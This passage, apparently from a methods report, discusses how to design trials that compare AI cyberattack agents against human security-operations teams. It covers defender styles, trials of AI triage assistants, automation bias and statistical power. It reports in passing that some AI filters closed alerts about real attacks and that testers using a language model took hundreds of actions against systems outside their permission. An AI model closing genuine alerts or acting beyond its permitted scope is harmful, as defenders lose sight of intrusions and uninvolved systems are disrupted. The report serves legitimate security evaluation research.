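With a small panel, the winner can depend on who happens to sign up. Suppose half of all defenders are isolators and the organisers recruit three at random. The quiet agent wins if at least two of the three are isolators, and the fast agent wins otherwise, so each has a 50% chance of winning. More runs against the same three defenders would not make the result less dependent on who was recruited.

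So it may be impossible to say which agent is stronger without specifying a mix of defenders. A trial report can give the result for each style, as in the first table, and let readers apply the mix in their own organisation or sector. Game theorists use similar tables. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) describes a method that uses a table in which each entry pairs one attacker policy with one defender policy. In the example above, a defender who could choose a style at random before each attack, and who expected the attacker to send whichever agent worked better, should isolate 38% of the time. Either agent would then succeed about 41.5% of the time.

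Interaction does not always reverse a ranking. If the quiet agent succeeded 60% of the time against hunters as well, it would lead by 40 points against isolators and 5 against hunters, so it would win on every panel. Organisers could then safely say which agent was stronger, though not by how much.

The game experiments can't show whether real defending styles cause reversals like the one in the example, because each player faced only one kind of attacker. Beeline was the more damaging attacker on average, but some players might have done better against Beeline than against Meander. To find out, researchers would need the same people to defend against both.

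### Whether a person's style is stable

A description of a panel's styles is useful only if the defenders keep to them, but the games suggest that people change their behaviour quickly. Prebot's players became less reactive and more proactive over seven games, in sessions of about 47 minutes. After the tenth step, those facing Beeline monitored more and removed less than those facing Meander. In Moisan and Gonzalez's experiment, more than 65% of the players facing the minimax attacker watched in the first round, but the rate fell to 44% within 20 rounds, while players facing the random attacker watched increasingly often.

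Part of a defender's apparent style is therefore a response to the attacker. But most of these defenders were beginners in an unfamiliar game, and a professional who has isolated machines on sight for ten years may change much more slowly. Aref and colleagues recommend longer studies to see whether the habit of staying after a win and switching after a loss weakens with experience.

The press release on patient attacks suggests that employers test analysts' tolerance for risk before hiring them, or change it through training. If training can change it, a test from last year may be out of date. A questionnaire also might not predict what people do under pressure. Watching defenders in practice runs seems more promising. Organisers could record how long each defender waits after recognising an intruder before isolating the machine, how much time they spend outside the alert queue, and whether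 they will take a busy server offline. They would need at least one fast and one quiet practice attack, since a defender who isolates a machine within two minutes during a noisy attack might still be a patient hunter when nothing seems urgent. The runs must also be long enough; Prebot's ten-step practice games would have been useless here because they ended before the two attackers had clearly diverged.

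Even a stable style may come from the employer's rules rather than the analyst's own preference. The water organisation's analysts in CISA's test were quick isolators, but they would have to become observers in a company where only a manager may disconnect a machine. Similarly, if trial organisers deduct points for every minute that a service is down, some of the isolators on their panel will start to wait and watch, and the quiet agent will lose part of its advantage.

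## How AI assistants change the spread among defenders

Employers now often give their analysts an assistant based on a language model. The assistant may narrow the gap in performance between defenders by doing much of the weaker analysts' work. But it also makes mistakes, so it may widen the gap between analysts who can spot them and those who can't.

### Where an assistant helps

In the invented intrusion, the analyst opened an alert about a program that had taken a password from a laptop's memory. An assistant could have explained the commands behind the alert and translated a question such as "where else has this account logged in today?" into the query language of the SOC's software. She might then have found the file server before isolating the laptop. Afterwards, the assistant could have drafted her report.

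An assistant is less reliable at deciding whether an alert is real, because the answer often depends on facts about the company that the assistant doesn't have. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as summaries and reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. One manager's assistant kept flagging the nightly backup as data theft, because both involve large encrypted transfers at night.

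Analysts who have the same assistant also differ in how much they use it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, describes a SOC where 45 analysts sent GPT-4 3,090 queries in ten months, about seven per analyst per month. Only some of the analysts kept using the model. The most common queries were for help with understanding a command (31%) and with writing or editing text (22%).

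### Why the gap can narrow or widen

Suppose that an assistant judges an alert correctly with probability a, and that an analyst accepts all its correct answers and catches a share c of its errors. The analyst's accuracy is then

a + (1 − a)c.

Working alone, a weaker analyst might be right 60% of the time and a stronger one 80%. With an assistant, the weaker analyst might catch 10% of its errors and the stronger one 60%.

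| | Weaker analyst | Stronger analyst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Assistant right 90% of the time | 91% | 96% | 5 points |
| Assistant right 50% of the time | 55% | 80% | 25 points |

With an assistant, the gap is 50 × (1 − a) points, where a is the fraction of the time the assistant is right. In this example, the assistant narrows the gap if it is right more than 60% of the time and widens it if it is right less often. An attack agent that uses familiar methods might face defenders who perform about equally well, while one that uses a new method faces defenders whose performance varies much more. Against the new method, the weaker analyst would do better without the assistant.

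### Trials with novices

The best-known experiments concern Security Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's security software. In October 2023, Edelman, Bono and colleagues tested 149 people with basic IT skills on a simulated ransomware attack and an email fraud (*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, 2024). The randomly chosen half who had Copilot averaged 9.67 out of 15 on multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, compared with 7.15 for the others.

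Participants also wrote a summary of the incident. Those with Copilot included 10.6 of 15 key facts on average, and those without it included 5.9. But Copilot users could paste in its summary, and the language model that graded the summaries was not told to look for unfounded claims. That is a serious omission, because fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors in a study of 50 real incidents cited in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026). The multiple-choice results are more convincing, although Edelman and colleagues work for or with the vendor and acknowledge that the tasks closely matched Copilot's features.

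Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, tested an assistant that is not a language model. It learns from past investigations, in this case simulated ones, which information is most useful for each kind of alert. Thirteen people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Correct | Seconds per alert |
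|---|---|---|
| All information, no assistant | 65.4% | 187 |
| Only the information ContextBuddy selected | 86.5% | 142 |
| ContextBuddy's selection, with the option to see everything | 65.4% | 183 |

ContextBuddy got 75% right by itself, so people using its selection did better than either the people or the software alone. However, each percentage comes from only 52 judgements, and the difference between 65.4% and 86.5% is 11 correct answers. Seven of these came from one type of alert, which nobody classified correctly under the other two conditions.

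The low score in the last row is even harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues varied the order of the first two conditions, but the third always came last and always used the same four alerts. Participants may have been tired, or the extra information may have confused them. If the information confused them, an option that experts would want could harm beginners.

The most direct evidence that AI assistants narrow the skill gap between defenders comes from reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 24 novices and 24 experts. With language models, the novices understood programs about twice as fast and reached the experts' level, while the experts hardly improved. Few analysts do reverse engineering during alert triage, though, so the gap between defenders in a trial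 may not close as much.

### Trials with professionals

Microsoft repeated its Copilot trial with 147 security professionals in the winter of 2023–24. Comparing their multiple-choice scores with the novices' suggests that Copilot almost eliminated the difference between the groups:

| Average score out of 15 | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Novices | 7.15 | 9.67 |
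| Difference | 1.92 | 0.07 |

But the novices and professionals were tested in separate trials, and some of the other results are strange. Without Copilot, the professionals' summaries contained fewer key facts than the novices' (4.7 against 5.9). With Copilot, the professionals scored lower than the novices on questions about the right response (2.97 out of 5 against 3.87). Novices are unlikely to be better at responding to incidents. The professionals may have made less effort, or struggled without their usual tools. Group averages also can't show whether individual professionals became more alike.

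The professionals with Copilot worked 23% faster overall at the same accuracy, but 26% slower on the response questions. Edelman and colleagues suspect the slowdown occurred because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports a later Microsoft trial in which IT administrators' accuracy rose 35%, the same gain as for the novices and far above the security professionals' 7%.

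The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, ran a newer trial with support from the company Dropzone AI. In it, 148 people with SOC or incident response experience investigated two alerts, with or without Dropzone's AI assistant. The association announced that the assisted group was 22% more accurate on the first alert and 29% more accurate on the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracies of 97% with the assistant and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second, which are improvements of only 13% and 5%. The gains in speed, 45% and 61%, are the same in both accounts.

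*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested what happens when the assistant is wrong, which the results above do not show. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Microsoft's assistant had classified all the emails correctly, so Bono falsified some of its verdicts. One group of analysts saw the verdicts and brief explanations, and a control group saw neither.

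| | Saw the verdicts | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a malicious email falsely labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Accepted a harmless email correctly labelled harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Reported a malicious email correctly labelled malicious | 88% | 82% |

We can convert the first two rows into sensitivity (d′). Among emails labelled harmless, the control group reported 83% of the malicious ones and 35% of the harmless ones, a d′ of about 1.3. Analysts who saw the labels reported 54% and 14%, a d′ of about 1.2. So the label "harmless" barely changed how well analysts could tell malicious emails from harmless ones, and mainly made them want more evidence before reporting one. These figures are rough because each analyst saw only one malicious email with a false label.

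Bono's main result is that the assistant let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain comes from letting the assistant close the emails it classifies as harmless, so that analysts never see them. If the assistant misclassifies a malicious email as harmless, the best analysts miss it along with the worst, so there is no spread among analysts on that email.

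A poor filter could often close alerts about real attacks before analysts see them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that closed about 90% of false alarms, but also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it had seen evidence of an attack. This removed 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue altogether. If all the teams in a trial used this filter, the differences between them would look small against an agent that could get past it, and adding more teams would not reveal the problem.

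### Over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Professionals might be less prone to it than the volunteers in most experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did a task from their own job. But Bono's analysts missed far more when the label was wrong, even though they were also doing a familiar task.

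Thurner's interviewees rated over-reliance on AI as the greatest risk in almost every interview, above invented facts and data leaks. A few admitted they didn't always check a model's output. They blamed inexperience, habit, time pressure and exhaustion, among other things. One manager said analysts skip a review because the model has been working well, then "skip it again and again".

Some interviewees also argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. Thurner and colleagues note that this conflicts with the view that models help juniors most. Both could be true, as in the worked example, where the weaker analyst gains 31 points with a good assistant and loses 5 with a bad one. The interviews record opinions rather than performance, and Thurner and colleagues suggest that future research compare senior and junior analysts with and without a model under time pressure.

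Such an experiment would also help with long trials, because tiredness could make an assistant either more helpful or more harmful. In the Dropzone trial, the completeness of investigations fell by 29% from the first alert to the second among people without the assistant, but by 16% among those with it. An assistant may therefore make up for some of a tired analyst's omissions. But if exhausted analysts stop checking its work, its mistakes will do more damage in the fifteenth hour of a run than in the first.

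### Evidence from hacking contests

Contests have tested far more people, but on attack rather than defence. Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, ran one in November 2025 with 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams without them. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the two groups at different levels of the ranking:

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to without | Speed advantage with AI |
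|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

The advantage of teams with AI in solving challenges shrank as teams got better, while their advantage in speed grew. The weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops, according to the technology news site IT Brief New Zealand. AI may thus narrow the spread among defenders in one outcome and widen it in another. In a trial of attack agents, assistants could make defenders more alike in whether they detect an attack but less alike in how long they take to contain it. The teams were not randomly assigned, though, so those that chose to enter with AI may have differed in other ways.

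Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that AI agents had accounts in 17 of the top 25 teams in the company's 2026 contest for corporate teams. Agents had accounts in 33 of the top 100 teams, and therefore in only 16 of the 75 teams ranked below the top 25. If strong teams adopt assistants first, the spread among defenders could grow even if assistants help weak teams more. Hack The Box cautions that the pattern does not prove agents caused the better results, and agent accounts earned only 4.6% of all points.

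These contests also make it easy to catch an AI agent's mistakes, because a team learns whether an answer is right as soon as it submits it. A defender who wrongly closes an alert may never find out, so the ability to check an assistant's work probably matters more in a SOC than in the contests.

Penetration testing, in which people attack a network with permission, is closer to real work. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, paired 40 testers by experience and gave one tester in each pair a language model for an eight-hour test. The average score was 26.75 without the model and 65.95 with it, but the highest score, 158, came from a tester without one. Thirteen of the 20 testers with the model got into the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without.

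The testers differed most in how well they controlled the model. Testers with the model took 505 actions against systems they had no permission to touch, compared with 8 by testers without it, and four people accounted for 87% of the 505. Defenders whose assistants can isolate machines or disable accounts might vary just as much in how many uncompromised systems they shut down.

### What a trial needs to record about tools

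A note that the defenders "had AI assistance" is nearly useless, and adding the model's name is not enough. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on the same 35 alerts. GPT-5 judged 34 correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 31. The procedure around a model can matter far more. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), the same model with the same alerts and evidence missed 40.4% of attacks under ordinary procedures, but only 3.1% when it had to state its reasoning for a separate review and meet a higher standard of evidence before closing an alert.

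For another organisation to compare its results with a trial's, it would need to know:

- the assistant's model, version, instructions and review procedure
- which logs and company records the assistant could search
- which alerts it closed or reordered before a person saw them
- whether it could isolate machines or disable accounts without approval
- how much each defender had used it before
- what each defender asked, what the assistant answered and whether the defender followed the answer

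The last item lets organisers tell whether a team was fooled or its assistant was. They also have to decide whether to give every team the same assistant. Doing so removes one source of differences between teams, but it puts those that normally use another assistant at a disadvantage, as may have happened to Microsoft's professionals.

Results from defenders without assistants quickly become outdated as a standard for judging new attack agents. Suppose that unassisted analysts caught an agent in 60% of runs in 2023, and that analysts with an assistant catch a newer agent in 75% of runs in 2026. The newer agent could still be harder to catch, because the 2026 analysts might have caught the old one in 90% of runs. Results with assistants also become outdated. The Copilot trials, for example, measured the product as it was between October 2023 and January 2024, including its slow start.

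Organisers could remove the assistants to match the conditions of 2023, but today's defenders may not have the same skills as defenders did then. One of Thurner's interviewees expected analysts' own skills to fade as they depended more on language models. Analysts who have worked with an assistant for three years may do worse without it than their predecessors, who never had one.

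## How defender differences distort a comparison of attack agents

Two teams with identical assistants can get very different results against the same attack agent. Organisers who compare two agents therefore need to know how much of the gap in the agents' results could come from differences between the teams each one faced. They can calculate this with a short formula if they know roughly how much teams vary.

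### The parts of a single result

Suppose a trial scores each run from 0 to 100 by how much of the attack path the agent completed. The score is then

result = average + agent effect + defender effect + interaction + chance.

Suppose the average score across all agents and teams is 50, and agent A averages 5 points more. In one run, A faces a strong team that typically holds attackers to 20 points below average. The team is weaker than usual against A's methods, which adds 8 points, but A wastes an hour on a dead end, which takes off 10. A scores 50 + 5 − 20 + 8 − 10 = 33, and anyone who saw only that run would think A was a poor attacker.

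D is the between-defender variance, I is the interaction variance and R is the run-to-run variance. In the example below, the standard deviations are 20, 8 and 10 points, so D = 400, I = 64 and R = 100. Agent B is 5 points worse than the average of the two agents, so the true gap between them is 10 points.

These values are invented but not unrealistic. No published trial seems to have measured all three for AI attackers and human defenders. In the Cry Wolf experiment, hit rates had a standard deviation of 17 or 18 points after adjustment for luck. With the invented values, the agents account for about 4% of the variance in scores, while the type of attacker explained 6% in Prebot's defence game.

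### Different teams or the same teams

The *standard error* of the measured gap is roughly how far the measured gap would fall from the true gap if organisers repeated the trial with newly recruited teams. The standard error depends on whether the two agents face the same teams or different ones.

Take different teams first. Agent A attacks n teams, k times each. Averaging k runs against one team divides the chance variance by k but leaves the other two parts alone, so a team's average has a variance of D + I + R/k. Averaging over n teams divides all of this by n. Agent B's average has the same variance, and the variances of two independent averages add up when one is subtracted from the other. The standard error is therefore

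√[2(D + I + R/k)/n].

If both agents attack the same n teams, organisers can subtract B's score from A's within each team. A strong team lowers both scores equally, so the defender effect disappears from the difference. The interaction and chance remain, once for each agent, which gives

√[2(I + R/k)/n].

With six teams and one run per team, the first formula gives √(2 × 564/6) ≈ 13.7 points and the second gives √(2 × 164/6) ≈ 7.4.

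| Six teams per agent, one run each | Different teams | Same teams |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 13.7 points | 7.4 points |
| Chance that the weaker agent comes out ahead | 23% | 9% |
| Teams needed for 80% power | 89 per agent | 26 in all |

The second row assumes that measured gaps follow a bell curve around the true gap of 10. With different teams, the standard error is 13.7, so zero is 10/13.7 = 0.73 standard errors below the true gap, and about 23% of measured gaps would fall below zero.

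*Power* is the chance that a trial detects a real difference. At the usual 5% level, a measured gap counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in all. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to the gap and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × 2(D + I + R/k)/gap²

for different teams, and the same without D for shared ones. (Organisers also have to estimate the variances from the trial itself, which adds one or two teams to the figures in the table.)

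Either design would be hard to staff. If the same 26 teams faced both agents, they would have to defend 52 runs, or about 800 hours on duty in total at the median length of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. Using separate teams would require 89 per agent, or 178 in total, which is probably more than anyone could recruit.

A significant result from a trial with six different teams per agent can also mislead. The measured gap would have to reach about 27 points to be significant, nearly three times the true gap, so any significant result would badly exaggerate the difference. About one in thirty significant results would favour the wrong agent.

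Organisers who have shared teams need to use the pairing when they analyse the results. In the invented trial with three teams, the differences between agents A and B within each team were 10, −10 and 30 minutes, which have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is 20/√3 ≈ 11.5 minutes. Someone who ignored which team produced which time would calculate 25.8 minutes from the same six results. (Even 11.5 is larger than the gap, so that trial provided hardly any evidence that A was more dangerous.)

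Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same pairing for tests in which two language models answer the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free". Pairing has drawbacks with people, though. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that participants who experience both conditions may carry something over from the first to the second, or guess what the study is about. For example, a team that has just spent a day defending against agent A will face agent B with recent experience and less energy.

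### Why more runs cannot replace more teams

Restarting an agent is much easier than recruiting another team, so organisers may prefer to run each pairing many times. The table shows the effect of these repeated runs, using the same invented values. Each cell gives the standard error and the chance that the weaker agent comes out ahead.

| Teams per agent | Runs per team | Different teams | Same teams |
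|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 13.7 points, 23% | 7.4 points, 9% |
| 6 | 5 | 12.7 points, 22% | 5.3 points, 3% |
| 6 | Unlimited | 12.4 points, 21% | 4.6 points, 2% |
| 30 | 1 | 6.1 points, 5% | 3.3 points, 0.1% |

When the agents face different teams, five times as many runs reduce the error by only one point, because k divides only R in the formula. More runs give a more precise estimate of how agent A does against its six teams, but they don't correct for those teams happening to be weak. Spreading the same 30 runs over 30 teams instead of six cuts the error by more than half.

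Repeating runs helps more with shared teams, because most of the error there comes from chance. Five runs per pairing would lower the number of shared teams needed for 80% power from 26 to 14, but the total number of runs would rise from 52 to 140, so this saves effort only if finding a team is much harder than keeping one on duty. However often they defended, six shared teams would detect the 10-point gap at most 58% of the time. The calculation assumes that the teams learn nothing between runs, although they certainly would.

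Psychologists have run into the same limit. Judd and colleagues show that when people respond to a sample of faces or words, adding more people without adding more faces or words raises statistical power only to a ceiling below 100%. They think many researchers expect that enough participants will guarantee a result. In one research area they mention, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge.

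Miller finds this limit in tests of language models, where a model can answer each question several times. In one example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

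Organisers could also reduce chance by lowering the agent's "temperature", a setting in most language models that controls how much their answers vary. Miller advises against this because it changes the model being tested and may only move the variance elsewhere. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers some true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and others 40% of the time. With its randomness removed, it always gets the first kind right and the second kind wrong. An attack agent with its randomness turned off might likewise try the same trick on every team, always beating the teams that fall for it and never beating the others. This would replace chance with interaction, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

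### Counting runs as if they were independent

In a trial with six teams per agent and five runs per team, the five runs against each team resemble one another because the same people defended in all of them. Treating the 30 runs per agent as 30 independent pieces of evidence is a mistake called *false replication* (or pseudoreplication).

The *intraclass correlation* measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variance that runs in the same group have in common. For one agent's runs against one team, it is

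ρ = (D + I)/(D + I + R) = 464/564 ≈ 0.82.

If ρ were 0, the runs would be independent. If it were 1, every run against a team would have the same result and the repeats would add nothing. In between, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative is

nk/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 30/(1 + 4 × 0.82) ≈ 7.

So 30 runs give about as much information as seven runs against seven different teams. An analyst who treated all 30 as independent would calculate a standard error of about 6 points instead of 12.7. If the two agents were equally good, this analyst would find a statistically significant difference more than a third of the time, instead of the intended 5%. When both agents face the same teams, an analyst who treated the 30 paired differences as independent would still find a false difference about 22% of the time.

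The same mistake, treating related results as independent, occurs in tests without people. Miller describes a reading test called DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong. The correct standard error for Anthropic's models was about three times the naive one, so the test was only as informative as roughly 1,000 unrelated questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction was only 10%, so no single adjustment works for every test. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, similarly criticize tests that treat related prompts as independent.

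The simplest remedy is to average each team's runs, then analyse the six team averages for each agent. Miller's clustered standard errors serve much the same purpose in large tests, but such formulas tend to give standard errors that are too small when there are only a few groups. Miller also suggests reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. Similarly, a trial should be reported as "six teams, five runs each" rather than "30 runs".

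*LearnLM* (2024), a report on Google's AI tutors, handled the problem well. Participants playing learners used each AI system several times, and experts rated each system several times. The analysis accounted for these repeated measurements to avoid "artificially inflating our certainty".

### Yes-or-no outcomes, floors and ceilings

Organisers may record only whether the agent reached its objective. Suppose agent A succeeds in 55% of runs against randomly chosen teams and agent B in 45%. A yes-or-no result with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is close to 0.25 for both agents. With six different teams per agent and one run each, the standard error of the gap is

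√[(0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55)/6] ≈ 0.287,

or 28.7 percentage points, more than twice the 13.7 points in the earlier example. Agent B would win more runs than A 26% of the time and tie 21% of the time, so the trial would pick the right agent barely more than half the time. For 80% power, it would need 389 teams per agent instead of 89.

The extra error comes from chance, which a single yes-or-no result can't average out. If teams' true rates of losing to an agent had the same spread as before, the intraclass correlation would be about 0.19. Repeated runs therefore help more with yes-or-no outcomes, and five per team would reduce the error from 28.7 to 17.0 points. More runs per team could not reduce it below 12.4 points, the same limit as before.

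Adding or subtracting a fixed number of percentage points for each team also fails near 0% and 100%. An agent that already succeeds 98% of the time can gain at most two points against a weak team. Statisticians therefore usually work with the *odds*, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from AISI (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), adds up the effects on the logarithm of the odds and then converts the result back into a probability.

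Suppose strong teams cut any agent's odds to a third and weak teams triple them. The table shows how often two agents would succeed.

| | Strong team | Average team | Weak team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with even odds | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Agent with odds of 49 to 1 | 94% | 98% | 99% |

The difference in skill between the strong and weak teams is the same in both rows, but their results differ by 50 points against the first agent and about 5 against the second. Someone who tested only the second agent might conclude that defenders are all about equally skilled. If the teams were good enough to stop both agents every time, the trial would have the opposite problem, a floor. It would show no difference between agents or between teams, and readers might mistake this for evidence that no such differences exist.

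The table also shows an interaction in percentage points, since the agents are 69 points apart against strong teams and 24 against weak ones. The interaction disappears when the results are expressed as odds, because the second agent's odds are 49 times the first's against both kinds of team. An interaction that comes only from the choice of scale can't reverse a ranking. The reversals between fast and quiet agents in the earlier example of defending styles would remain on any sensible scale.

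The usual formula for the standard error, √[p(1 − p)/n], fails when an agent wins all of its runs or none of them. GPT-6.2 Astra won 12 runs out of 12 on Zero Energy, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the next run were certain to succeed. An exact calculation shows that 12 wins are compatible with a true success rate from about 74% to 100%.

### When the choice of defenders matters little

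Defenders distort a comparison more when they differ more in skill. The table shows the effect of changing only the standard deviation between teams. The true gap between the agents is always 10 points, each agent faces different teams, and each team completes one run.

| Standard deviation between teams | Weaker agent ahead, six teams per agent | Teams per agent for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 26 |
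| 5 points | 10% | 30 |
| 10 points | 14% | 42 |
| 20 points | 23% | 89 |
| 30 points | 30% | 168 |
| 40 points | 34% | 277 |

When defenders differ by up to about 5 points, sharing teams between agents makes little difference, and organisers might as well avoid the complications. All but two of the security services that MITRE tested in 2022 were about that similar in coverage, and an unlucky draw of teams would do less to distort a trial with such evenly matched defenders. When defenders differ by 40 points, picking an agent based on 12 teams is not much better than tossing a coin.

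Organisers could reduce differences in skill by recruiting defenders who resemble one another. Judd and colleagues point out that the results would then apply only to people like those recruited. Similarly skilled defenders are also hard to identify, because experience and certificates predict performance poorly.

Testing both agents against the same teams protects the comparison against D but not against the interaction, I. If the interaction had a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 8, the weaker agent would come out ahead in 22% of comparisons with six shared teams, almost as often as in the original example with different teams.

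A large difference between the agents matters more than any of these effects. If the true gap were 30 points rather than 10, the weaker agent would score higher only 1.4% of the time, even with six different teams per agent and a standard deviation of 20. With a gap of 50 points, this would happen about once in 8,000 trials.

The extreme case is an agent that always wins compared with one that never does, as in AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on a range without defenders. Suppose agent A beat all six of its human teams and agent B lost to all six of its own. If the organisers assigned the teams at random, differences in skill between the teams are an unlikely explanation. If the agents were equally good, A must have drawn the six weak teams. There are 924 ways to divide 12 teams into two groups of six, and only two of them put all the weak teams on one side, so the chance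 of such a split is 1 in 462, however much the teams differ. With three teams per agent the chance would be 1 in 10, so even three wins against three losses would not settle the matter.

### Samples of people and samples of networks

The idea that an experiment can have more than one sample comes from research on language. Psychologists would show a sample of words to a sample of people, then test only whether the result would hold for other people. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, argued that they should also test whether it would hold for other words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, wrote that researchers still seldom did this, despite many warnings. Their later review suggests that many failures to replicate experiments stem from this omission.

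In a trial of attack agents, the network plays the part of the words. All the figures above assume that organisers care about one particular range. If they want to know which agent is more dangerous on company networks in general, they have to allow for the possibility that their range happens to suit one agent. Suppose this agent–network interaction also has a standard deviation of 8 points. With m networks it adds 2 × 64/m to the variance of the gap:

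| Six shared teams, one run per agent | Standard error | Weaker agent ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Only this network matters | 7.4 points | 9% |
| One network stands for all | 13.5 points | 23% |
| Three networks, two teams on each | 9.9 points | 16% |

Using a single network undoes what the organisers gained by sharing teams. Adding more teams on the same network wouldn't help, for the same reason that adding more runs against the same team doesn't. Building a second range is expensive, but it might improve the comparison more than hiring another six teams.

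### How radiologists compare scanners

Radiology is the closest precedent for a trial of attack agents. Researchers who compare two types of scan need radiologists to interpret the images, and radiologists differ in skill. The standard solution is a study in which many radiologists interpret many cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* says the US Food and Drug Administration requires such studies before a product goes on sale, while *G4 & the balanced metric family* says the agency often recommends them.

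Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, use the same five-part model, with scans in place of agents and readers in place of defenders. They start from an earlier study in which five radiologists all read two types of magnetic resonance image from each of 114 patients, looking for tears in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. The outcome was the chance that a reader rated a randomly chosen patient with a tear as more suspicious than one without, counting ties as half. It averaged 0.941 for one type of image and 0.897 for the other, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

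Hillis and Schartz then calculated how many patients a new study would need for 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05:

| Radiologists, each interpreting both types of image | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | Over 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

With five radiologists, the study needs 213 patients, but with three it needs more than the program's limit of 2,000. If each radiologist interpreted only one type of image, the study would need 20 radiologists instead of eight for about the same number of patients. Sharing radiologists across image types reduces the number needed by less than sharing teams does in the invented trial, where 26 shared teams replace 178.

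Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. Researchers who can't get four can still draw conclusions about the readers they have. With five radiologists, answering this narrower question takes only 126 patients instead of 213. Organisers of a small trial can likewise test which agent does better against their six teams. Only chance variation between runs then matters, and five runs per pairing would reduce the standard error to √(2 × 100/30) ≈ 2.6 points. Repeated runs work well for this question, but it would be a mistake to report the result as if it applied to defenders in general.

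They also explain how to guess the interaction variance before a study. It is half the variance, across readers, of the true difference between the two tests, so an organiser can start by asking how much that difference might plausibly vary. In the invented trial, an interaction standard deviation of 8 points means that the true gap between agents A and B has a standard deviation of √(2 × 64) ≈ 11.3 points across teams. The middle 95% of teams would therefore have true gaps between −12 and 32 points, and B would be the more dangerous agent for about 19% of teams. An organiser who finds that many reversals implausible should assume a smaller interaction.

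Recent studies of AI in radiology follow similar methods. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* treated both readers and cases as samples from larger groups, and analysed decisions on whether to recall patients with a model for yes-or-no outcomes. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, recruited four consultants, four senior residents and nine less experienced residents to interpret 500 cases. It included more of the less experienced readers because they were expected to differ most. A trial with both veteran and junior defenders could likewise recruit more juniors.

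Radiology studies can present images in random order and wait at least a month before showing a reader the same patient again, by which time one scan among hundreds is easy to forget. This is hard to copy with cyber defenders, because a team that spent fifteen hours fighting an intruder will probably remember how it got in.

### Error bars in AI evaluations

People who test AI models have begun to adopt these methods, mostly for tests without human defenders. *evalci* (2026), a software package that uses decades-old methods to compare models, notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Miller's formula for the number of test questions is the same as the one for shared teams, with questions in place of teams. Miller's worked example requires 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between models, but that figure contains an arithmetic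 error, and the stated assumptions give 727. Trials with human defenders can use the same methods but cannot expect the same precision, because test designers can write a thousand questions but nobody can recruit a thousand defending teams.

Less statistical guidance is available for trials that use different defender teams for each agent. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends methods for small evaluations but does not yet offer any for comparing unpaired groups, because such comparisons are uncommon in AI testing.

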